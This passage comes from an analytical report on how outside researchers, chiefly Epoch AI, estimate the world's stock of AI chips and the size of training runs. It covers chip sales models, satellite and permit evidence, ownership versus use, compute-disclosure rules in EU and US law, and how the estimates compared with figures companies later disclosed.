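Epoch AI's full quarter-by-quarter model gives 4.3 million Hoppers by October 2025, close to the 4 million that Huang announced that month. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures, so the match is weaker evidence that the model is accurate. The same method gives 2.5 million Blackwells, or about 6.4 million H100e.

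An error in how revenue is split between chip generations partly cancels out in the total. Suppose Epoch AI credited Hopper with $10 billion that really came from Blackwell. At $30,000 per Hopper and about $37,000 per Blackwell, correcting the error removes 333,000 H100e from the Hopper count and adds about 675,000 to the Blackwell count. The total rises by roughly 340,000, less than 3% of the 13 million H100e or more that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An error that affects all prices doesn't cancel out, so if every price is 20% too high, every count is 17% too low.

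Researchers can use component orders to catch an error like that. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers three inputs: the most advanced silicon from TSMC, high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC's packaging process, which joins processor and memory on a single base. Multiplying each chip's estimated sales by the amount of each input it uses, then adding up the results, gives the total the chips should have used. Researchers can compare these totals with analysts' estimates of supply. They have to match the dates, since manufacturers use the memory and packaging well before the chips are sold.

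Evidence about packaging capacity can deserve more weight than it gets. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of that capacity to estimate that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) treats this as too low and uses data-centre evidence to put the total stock at 2.5 million. Amazon later gave a figure of 1.4 million.

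### Google's TPUs, where the price must also be inferred

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's design into a finished product and has TSMC manufacture it. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes how much Google pays in total or per chip, so Epoch AI has to infer both.

For the total, it starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal year 2025. Broadcom's executives said that custom processors made up about 65% of this, with networking chips making up the rest. Analysts' estimates suggest that Google accounted for about 90% of the custom processors:

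$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ $12 billion

Google's share is the weakest of these three numbers. Epoch AI could estimate it for 2024 because Meta, Broadcom's other big customer for custom processors, disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Meta disclosed this because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Subtracting Meta's spending from Broadcom's $8 to $8.5 billion of custom-processor revenue leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Google increased its total capital spending by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it came to $12 to $13 billion that year, which fits the first calculation.

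For the price, Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make. It estimates the cost of the processor die from TSMC's reported prices, the size of the die and the share of dies that come out faulty, then adds memory, packaging, and parts such as the circuit board. The newest model in the estimate, the v7, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Google's price depends on how much Broadcom adds:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

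Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs. The bank UBS estimated 55% on custom processors. Tan has rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%, and his remarks imply something closer to 60% or 65%. Epoch AI uses a range of 50% to 65%, with about 60% as the likeliest value. The choice makes a considerable difference to how many v7 chips Google gets for each $1 billion, here assuming a manufacturing cost of $5,000:

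| Broadcom's margin | Price per chip | Chips per $1 billion | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | 100,000 | 230,000 |
| 60% | $12,500 | 80,000 | 184,000 |
| 65% | $14,300 | 70,000 | 161,000 |

A forecaster who assumes a 50% margin when the true margin is 65% will overestimate the number of chips by 43%, even with perfect figures for Google's spending and the manufacturing cost. Epoch AI's simulation varies the margin along with its other inputs, so its published intervals include this uncertainty.

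The mix of models matters even more for the number of chips. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys about 244,000 of the cheaper v6e or 83,000 of the v7. The difference in H100e is much smaller, because the v7 is much faster. Google says little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies on conversations with experts and on Google's product announcements. It concludes that the production lines switch quickly from one generation to the next, which makes the mix easier to guess than if the transitions were slow, like Nvidia's.

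Outside estimates of TPU prices mostly agree with Epoch AI's. One research firm put three older models at $3,000, $4,000 and $6,000, all close to Epoch AI's medians. But it put the v7 at $8,000, against Epoch AI's $12,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money. Another analyst put the v7 at $13,000, and the news site The Information reported $12,000. Epoch AI's figure looks better supported, though these sources may not be independent.

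The method is also getting harder to apply because Broadcom no longer sells almost exclusively to Google. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan describes commitments to OpenAI and Meta, and to two unnamed customers whose shipments start in late 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that by the next quarter Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip and a new TPU, the 8i. So the customer shares and the product mix are changing at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. That estimate should probably have a wider range than the ones for 2024.

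### AMD, where the revenue share is missing

AMD's prices are better known than Google's, but its accounts combine AI chips with ordinary server processors. The company said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, out of $12.6 billion for the whole data-centre business. Epoch AI had less information for 2025. It estimated that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of the data-centre business's $3.24 billion revenue in the second quarter, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion.

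One of AMD's main chips at the time, the MI325X, sold for between $10,000 and $20,000. If AMD had sold nothing else that quarter, combining the extremes of price and revenue would give anywhere from 40,000 to 130,000 chips. That is a poor estimate of AMD's sales, but the uncertainty hardly affects the world total, because AMD's AI revenue in 2024 was about a twentieth of Nvidia's.

### Data centres from above

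Satellite images allow a count that starts from buildings instead of sales. Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and compares them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat they can remove. It then calculates the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment:

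IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 megawatts.

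Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing a building's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell in Nvidia's usual rack about 2,090. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold 69,000 H100s or 48,000 Blackwells, and the Blackwells would amount to 121,000 H100e. The two buildings might look identical from space, so unless the company has named the chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

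Local permits give details of plans and of equipment that images don't show clearly. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and the air-quality permit usually lists how many there are and how much power each produces. Backup capacity used to be a decent guide to a site's total power, but the largest AI data centres increasingly install less of it. Epoch AI therefore looks for several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it found six, including power figures, chip counts and cooling equipment. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

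Epoch AI's 80% intervals for its data-centre estimates extend by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, with an estimated 320,000 Trainium2 chips, the interval is about 213,000 to 480,000. The equivalent 90% interval, for comparison with those on chip sales, would be about 190,000 to 540,000. For IT power alone, Epoch AI says that 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

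It is unclear whether these intervals are wide enough. Based on product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. When it compared the model with other evidence, such as chip counts, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But it had already adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how the model would do at a new site. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

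The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Outsiders can therefore repeat its calculations more easily than its image analysis. SemiAnalysis also has a satellite-based model, but sells it to companies instead of publishing it.

The larger limitation is coverage. *AI data centers* reports that Epoch AI's database held 86 sites in September 2026. By December, the sites it listed had an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Small sites are easy to miss, and many countries don't put permits online. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

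The 46% also depends on the sales estimates, because Epoch AI gets it by dividing the compute it found by the compute it thinks exists. So the database can't confirm the world total, but it can rule out any total lower than the compute found, and it is good evidence about particular sites.

### Chips sold, owned and used

Epoch AI estimates the world stock at about 20 million H100e, based on the chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025. The estimate leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, as well as those of Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras, which Epoch AI thinks add less than 10%. According to Epoch AI, new capacity has been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, companies would sell around 25 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to about 45 million by the end of the year.

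Not all of those chips were running, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if chips enter service one quarter after they appear in the seller's accounts, or 12 million if they take two quarters. The gap is this large because so much of the stock was new. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it was down to weeks. But Nvidia often sells chips to server makers, so it may record the revenue well before the final customer receives them.

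Working out who owns the chips requires another set of estimates. Nvidia says that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI therefore uses estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and from Omdia, then checks them against the companies' capital spending. The analysts' figures for 2024 put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. That seemed wrong to Epoch AI, so it raised the share to about 13%. After adding the companies' own chips, it estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025.

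Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Google owns more than anyone, but it rents much of it to other companies and uses some for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading AI developers used at the end of 2025, shown here beside what their companies owned:

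| Developer | Owned by the company (million H100e) | Used by the developer (million H100e) | 90% interval for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | About 5 | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |

Adding the two columns would count some chips twice, because Anthropic rents from Google. The columns also differ in timing, because the ownership figures include chips that had not yet been installed. A forecaster estimating how large a run DeepMind could attempt should start from the 1.6 million, because starting from Google's 5 million would overstate the size threefold.

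Two methods of estimating OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 give nearly the same answer. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at that point, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI can also divide OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year by rental prices, which gives 1.64 million. This agreement is good evidence because the power figure and the bill are separate pieces of information. For the end of 2024, however, the methods give 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about 30%.

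The power figure is also ambiguous, because OpenAI didn't specify whether it meant total site power or IT power. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI puts the chance that OpenAI meant IT power at 90%.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. Because the memo came from a competitor, Epoch AI allows for a larger error in its estimate of Anthropic's capacity than in OpenAI's figure for its own.

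### Errors that the checks can miss

Large customers negotiate their prices in private, so even a well-sourced price may apply to only a few buyers. The bank HSBC estimated that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for $3 million, but Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by Apple's price would give 19% to 25% fewer chips than dividing it by HSBC's. Apple buys few AI chips compared with the big cloud companies, so its price is probably above average, but nobody outside Nvidia knows by how much.

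Looking up more prices helps only if the reports come from independent sources. Epoch AI's list of evidence on H100 prices includes several estimates from SemiAnalysis and a Financial Times report of $20,000 to $23,000, which was quoting SemiAnalysis. Likewise, Reuters reported that analysts thought Nvidia had sold about 1 million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. That works out at about $12,000 each, which agrees with other reports of the H20's price. But if the analysts calculated the revenue by multiplying 1 million by a price they had read, the agreement adds no evidence about the price.

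Analysts also read one another's work. SemiAnalysis says that its paying clients saw the implications of Google's TPU sales before they "became market consensus". It may well have been both right and first, but an outsider who later finds similar TPU forecasts from five banks can't tell whether five teams investigated the supply chain or only one did.

Epoch AI sometimes adjusts one source to match another, for good reasons. Omdia counts the chips that each large company bought, while Bloomberg estimates the companies' shares of Nvidia's revenue. To compare them, Epoch AI scales Omdia's counts so that the companies' combined share is consistent with Bloomberg's. The comparison then fairly tests how the companies rank, but it can't reveal an error in their combined share.

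The datasets also depend on one another. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chips from its data centres, and it uses the ownership data to guess which chips other data centres contain. It says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. Even so, its Nvidia sales model affects the world total, the ownership shares and the conversion of OpenAI's gigawatts into H100e. An error in that model could distort all three without making them disagree.

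## The view that outside estimates cannot replace disclosure

Some quantities leave no record that outsiders can see, so analysts can't check them by comparing one record with another. A satellite image of a data centre in Malaysia can show roughly how many chips it holds, but not who is renting them, and the rental contracts are private. People who stress this limit argue that even skilled estimators with a better model couldn't overcome it, because the public evidence fits too many different answers.

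ChinaTalk came to this conclusion after trying to count all the computing power available to China. Its median estimate was 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and it called the answer "unknowable for any tight ranges". The author was confident of being right only to within an order of magnitude, which is much wider than the published range. The largest unknown was the chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The author estimated these by adding up the known foreign projects and applying a multiplier to account for unknown ones. The multiplier's range is a judgement because there is no record to base it on.

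Training runs have the same problem. Suppose an outsider knows that a developer has 100,000 H100s and keeps them busy for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. The chips would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. That could be one record-sized run, ten runs of 3.4 × 10²⁵, or a small run and many experiments. No run in that period could be larger than the total, but only the developer knows how the total was divided.

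### Asking cloud providers who their customers are

ChinaTalk recommends a "know your customer" rule, which would require cloud providers to identify who rents their chips, as banks must do with account holders. The Biden administration proposed one in January 2024, and ChinaTalk wants the Commerce Department to put it into effect. It also supports the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to chips used over the internet.

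A rule for American providers would miss part of the market. Much of the capacity ChinaTalk raises concerns about is in Southeast Asia, some of it with small specialised cloud companies headquartered outside the United States. The author has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking such companies for capacity, but doesn't know how many of the companies agree. ChinaTalk therefore also calls for a mechanism to make Nvidia tell the government who is using these companies' chips.

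Customers' names alone wouldn't improve the estimates, either. Providers would have to report how much each customer rents, and a customer with something to hide could rent through a shell company. The reports would go to officials, not forecasters. ChinaTalk's author hopes that the US government already keeps a credible estimate in secret. If it does, the public estimates repeat work that officials have done with better data.

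### What developers used to publish and what they publish now

Until 2023, leading developers often published the information forecasters need. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the training compute of each version, including 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM gave 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, from which anyone can calculate training compute of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety.

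*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they had disclosed about their main model as of May 2025. Nine of its 100 questions concern compute, including how much the final training run used, how long it took and what hardware it ran on. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got all nine points. DeepSeek got four, and AI21 Labs and Meta got two each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI got one each, for naming who supplied their computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney got zero.

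Only IBM and Writer stated how much compute their final run used, and both train cheap models. IBM put the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 to $8 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run alone cost about $490 million. Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most compute were the ones whose developers disclosed the least. So a forecaster who used only disclosed figures would have a sample of small models and could not tell how fast the frontier was moving.

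The index is a bit harsh on some developers, because they get credit only for stating a figure, even if outsiders can work it out. DeepSeek got no credit for the compute of its final run. But R1, the model scored, is a post-trained version of V3, and anyone can calculate V3's pre-training compute from DeepSeek's published figures.

It is also hard to tell from the index how much disclosure has declined. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter. Individual cases are clearer evidence. AI21 Labs disclosed a compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers complained. The share of contacted companies that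 agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Newer data show no recovery in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's database as of February 2026, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. According to the report, outsiders can estimate training compute independently, and it is still rising. But the report also warns that nobody can fully substantiate the recent comparison between American and Chinese models, because the American developers haven't reported their compute. These findings are compatible because a comparison between two countries' leading models depends on a few estimates, whose errors don't cancel out as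 they would in a trend across dozens of models.

### What the law collects

The European Union's AI Act requires more than any American law. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the amount of compute used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this and related duties. Developers can estimate the compute from either their hardware use or the model's design, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. They must record their method, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

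The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk" and requires its developer to notify the Commission within two weeks. This duty can begin before training starts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that developers of large models allocate their compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to know that a model will exceed the threshold.

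None of these figures has to become public. Developers give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, and the European Commission (2025) promises to protect trade secrets in what it collects. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of fines may well make the confidential figures more accurate, but it won't make them available to outside forecasters.

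Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that can't be expected to know or estimate the original compute can use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

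Figures accurate to 30% would be very valuable to forecasters. With only two years of data, if each model's compute is known to within a factor of 3, a 5x growth trend could be anywhere between 3.1x and 8.0x. Accuracy to within 30% would narrow that to between 4.5x and 5.6x, though the range would be somewhat wider in practice because models differ in size. Forecasters could then see a slowdown from 5x to 3x within two years.

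The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A complete list would show which models had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, though not by how much, and the Commission can add models below that threshold for other reasons. Forecasters could use the list to check how many large models are missing from their databases. They have particular trouble with models trained on less compute. In 2025 Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable enough for its main dataset and also had a specific compute estimate.

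In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. The reports would have covered the two quantities forecasters want most, the sizes of the largest runs and the largest clusters, but would have been confidential. The rule was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final.

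California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers have to publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses before releasing it. Large developers also have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and doesn't require a compute figure either.

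Forecasters can still use these two laws to check their projections. If a developer is required to publish the Californian report for a model, that model's training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Counting the reports could help show which projection was closest. The test would be rough, though, because a cautious developer might publish the same report for a smaller model, and laws in two American states don't apply to a model that its developer never offers there.

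### Who gains from a high or a low figure

Without a legal duty to publish, companies and governments choose which figures to release, and they usually have something to gain from the choice.

A high figure helps a developer raise money, and OpenAI told investors that it had more capacity than Anthropic. A low figure can advertise efficiency, as DeepSeek's $5.6 million did. Staying under 10²⁵ FLOP also spares a developer the EU's duties on systemic risk. The 30% margin could help here, since a developer whose run took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could estimate 9 × 10²⁴ and be only 25% out. This incentive is not evidence that any developer has done so. Many developers gain most by publishing nothing. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their compute as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it.

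Chipmakers want investors to expect high demand. DeepSeek's low figure threatened that expectation, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day in January 2025 as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. Nvidia also gains from figures that make export controls look futile. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. Those figures may be accurate, but they don't show whether the controls failed, because the controls could have cut China's total supply while giving Huawei more of the market.

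Governments can benefit from both high and low figures. A low count of Huawei's chips made American export controls look effective, and a high one later supported relaxing them. Researchers have interests too. ChinaTalk uses the width of its own range to argue for reporting rules, and Wan and colleagues suggest that governments may need to compel disclosure. Readers can inspect the evidence in both cases, because ChinaTalk published the code for its simulations and anyone can look up whether OpenAI has stated its training compute.

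A figure from an interested party is most useful when outsiders can test part of it. DeepSeek published enough technical detail for outsiders to check its $5.6 million training cost figure, but Huang did not do so for his market share figures.

### What better disclosure would settle

Estimators can fairly reply that what companies already disclose is often confusing. Amazon said its chips had "landed", which is an unclear term, and what Nvidia called GPUs turned out to be dies. Official statistics can be just as unclear. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones.

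Even the most open companies publish figures that are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues calculate that final training accounted for about 20% of IBM's costs and 80% of Writer's. IBM attributes $4 million of its $10 million to processing data, while Writer lists nothing for that. Writer may have spent very little on data or recorded the expense elsewhere.

Still, an ambiguous disclosure can be much better than none. The possible readings of OpenAI's 1.9-gigawatt figure differ by a factor of about 1.3, whereas the two outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of four. Stating the number format, the date and what the total covers would remove most of the remaining doubt, and would take the company little extra work once it had decided to publish.

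Confidential reports are a harder problem. Regulators could publish totals without naming companies, as statistical agencies do, but so few developers train the largest models that each could subtract its own figure and make a good guess at its rivals' figures. Regulators could avoid this by publishing the totals a year or two late. Forecasters would then have reliable figures for fitting trends and testing old estimates, though they would still have to guess the figures for the latest models.

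Some questions can be answered without a precise figure. GPT-4.5 exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a wide margin on either estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵ or 2.6 × 10²⁶. But the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, so outsiders would need OpenAI's own figure to know whether the model exceeds it.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100e, or 9% to 24% of a world stock of about 20 million. That range is enough to reject a claim that China has caught up with the United States in hardware, but it is too wide to settle whether a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies would be worth its cost to cloud providers, because the ban might affect 600,000 H100e or three times as many.

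## How estimates compared with figures companies later disclosed

Only a handful of published ranges for AI chips can be checked against a figure the company later disclosed. Several of the available estimates were made after the disclosure, and these don't properly test the method because an estimator who already knows the answer can adjust a model until it matches.

### Amazon's Trainium2

In the clearest test, the estimate was 1.8 times the figure the company later disclosed. In early January 2026, You and colleagues estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. About a month later, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed".

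Epoch AI recorded the correction in its changelog on 23 March, without mentioning the original range. Its researchers had given a range of 2 to 3 million, which they called plausible without giving a probability. In the data table behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, dated late January, they were "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. Amazon's figure was 30% below 2 million. Epoch AI's usual interval, a factor of 1.5 in either direction, would also have missed Amazon's figure, because applying it to the range's midpoint of 2.5 million gives a lower end of 1.67 million.

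Amazon's figure is approximate. Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* reports that Amazon said "over 1.4 million" on its earnings call. The count probably describes early February rather than the end of December, and it may leave out chips awaiting installation. Epoch AI suggests that these issues together might add an error of about 10%. For the original range to be right, Amazon would have needed another 600,000 uninstalled chips.

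The estimate started from two campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi:

1.3 million chips at the campuses ÷ 0.52 (their share of all Trainium2) = 2.5 million

Both inputs were wrong in ways that raised the total. The campus count included 1 million chips in Indiana because Amazon had said it would have that many online by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* had also forecast just under a million for the largest campus. You et al. admitted that some of the chips might not be running yet, but argued that Amazon had very likely bought them. Epoch AI now estimates 714,000 chips for Indiana and about 1.03 million for the two campuses together, so the original count was 1.26 times the current estimate.

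The larger error was in the share. If the campuses held 1.03 million of 1.4 million chips, their share was 74%, not 52%, and this raised the estimate by another factor of 1.42. Multiplying 1.26 by 1.42 gives 1.79, the whole excess. (The split between the two errors depends on the 1.03 million, which is still an estimate.)

You et al. had some evidence for a larger share. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% in the quarter after the campuses came online. If all that growth came from the campuses, they brought in 60% of the revenue, and the Indiana site kept expanding afterwards. But Amazon also used chips for its own products, and Omdia had counted over a million Amazon AI chips in 2024, before the campuses opened, so You et al. settled on about half. Amazon has since reported that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than one million Trainium2s, over 70% of the disclosed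 total.

There were also clues to the total itself, though they are easier to see in hindsight. One was Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.1 to 1.4 million chips for 2025, which You and colleagues had rejected as too low. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was four times that of 2024. On that ratio, about 1.1 million of Amazon's 1.4 million chips date from 2025, which is at the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range. In December, *Amazon's Trainium2 Chip Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025) reported that Amazon had more than a million of the chips in production. That figure was a minimum, but Amazon would probably have given a higher one if it had 2.5 million chips.

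After the disclosure, Epoch AI published a more careful version of the data-centre calculation. It assumed that the two campuses held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. This gave an estimate of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval, and the model implies roughly a 9% chance of a total that low or lower. Epoch AI wrote up these assumptions when it already knew Amazon's figure, so the comparison doesn't test the model's ability to predict.

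The mistake had little effect on the world total. The extra 1.1 million chips were equivalent to about 740,000 H100e, or 5% of the 15 million that Epoch AI had announced in January. Epoch AI was right about which estimate was weakest, as it says in its description of the dataset that it trusts the Trainium estimate least and the Nvidia estimate most.

### Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells

Nvidia's figures came before Epoch AI's estimates. Jensen Huang announced them in October 2025, and Epoch AI released its chip data the following January.

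Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million Hoppers is 8% above Huang's figure of 4 million. Adding up the low ends and the high ends of Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives a range of 3.6 to 5.1 million. This range is wider than a 90% interval for the total should be, unless every quarter's error goes in the same direction.

The close match is partly due to hindsight. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than the researchers intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and raised the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to its original value.

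Huang also said that Hopper had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, whereas Epoch AI attributes $126 billion to it. Epoch AI suggests that some of the difference could be revenue from the L40, a cheaper chip that its model leaves out. That explanation would require close to $20 billion of L40 sales, and one analyst forecast only $2 to $3 billion for 2023. Server parts, software, or revenue from other chip generations might explain more of the difference, but nobody outside Nvidia has the figures to test this.

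Rounding alone may explain the difference. If Huang rounded to one significant figure, his 4 million could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 million and his $100 billion anything from $95 to $150 billion. Epoch AI's figures fit both ranges, but the ranges are consistent with any average price from $21,000 to $43,000. In 2024, well before Huang spoke, SemiAnalysis had put the average price at $24,000. That is within 4% of the $25,000 average implied by Huang's figures, although the rounding makes the agreement less impressive than it looks.

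Epoch AI did not reconcile its Blackwell estimate with Nvidia's figure. Its estimate of 2.54 million chips is 15% below the 3 million it infers from Huang's figure of 6 million dies, at two dies per chip. Adding up the low and high ends of its quarterly estimates gives a wide range, 2.17 to 2.97 million, but even that falls just short of 3 million. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would hardly have rounded up to 6 million.

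News reports also differ on the period. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) describes the 6 million as shipments over four quarters, and CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) as shipments "so far this year". If CRN is right, the 200,000 or so Blackwells that Epoch AI assigns to late 2024 don't count, and the gap grows from 15% to 22%. (CRN also has Nvidia selling four billion Hoppers, so its wording may not deserve much weight.)

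One of Epoch AI's explanations for its low Blackwell count is that it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. If this error accounts for its extra 300,000 Hoppers, it credited about $9 billion to the wrong generation, enough for 240,000 Blackwells at $37,000 each. Adding those would raise the Blackwell count to 2.78 million and close about half the gap. But Nvidia's comments on the split between generations were fairly specific, so an error this large isn't very likely.

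Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high. Its estimates imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, or $39,000 per chip. Dividing the same revenue by 3 million chips gives $33,000 each, which is within the $30,000 to $35,000 per chip implied by HSBC's estimate for a unit containing two Blackwells. Epoch AI used the prices of the version sold with Nvidia's own processors. Including cheaper versions would lower the average, but most Blackwells seem to have gone into racks that use the expensive version. Both explanations remain untested because Nvidia publishes neither its prices nor the mix of versions it sells.

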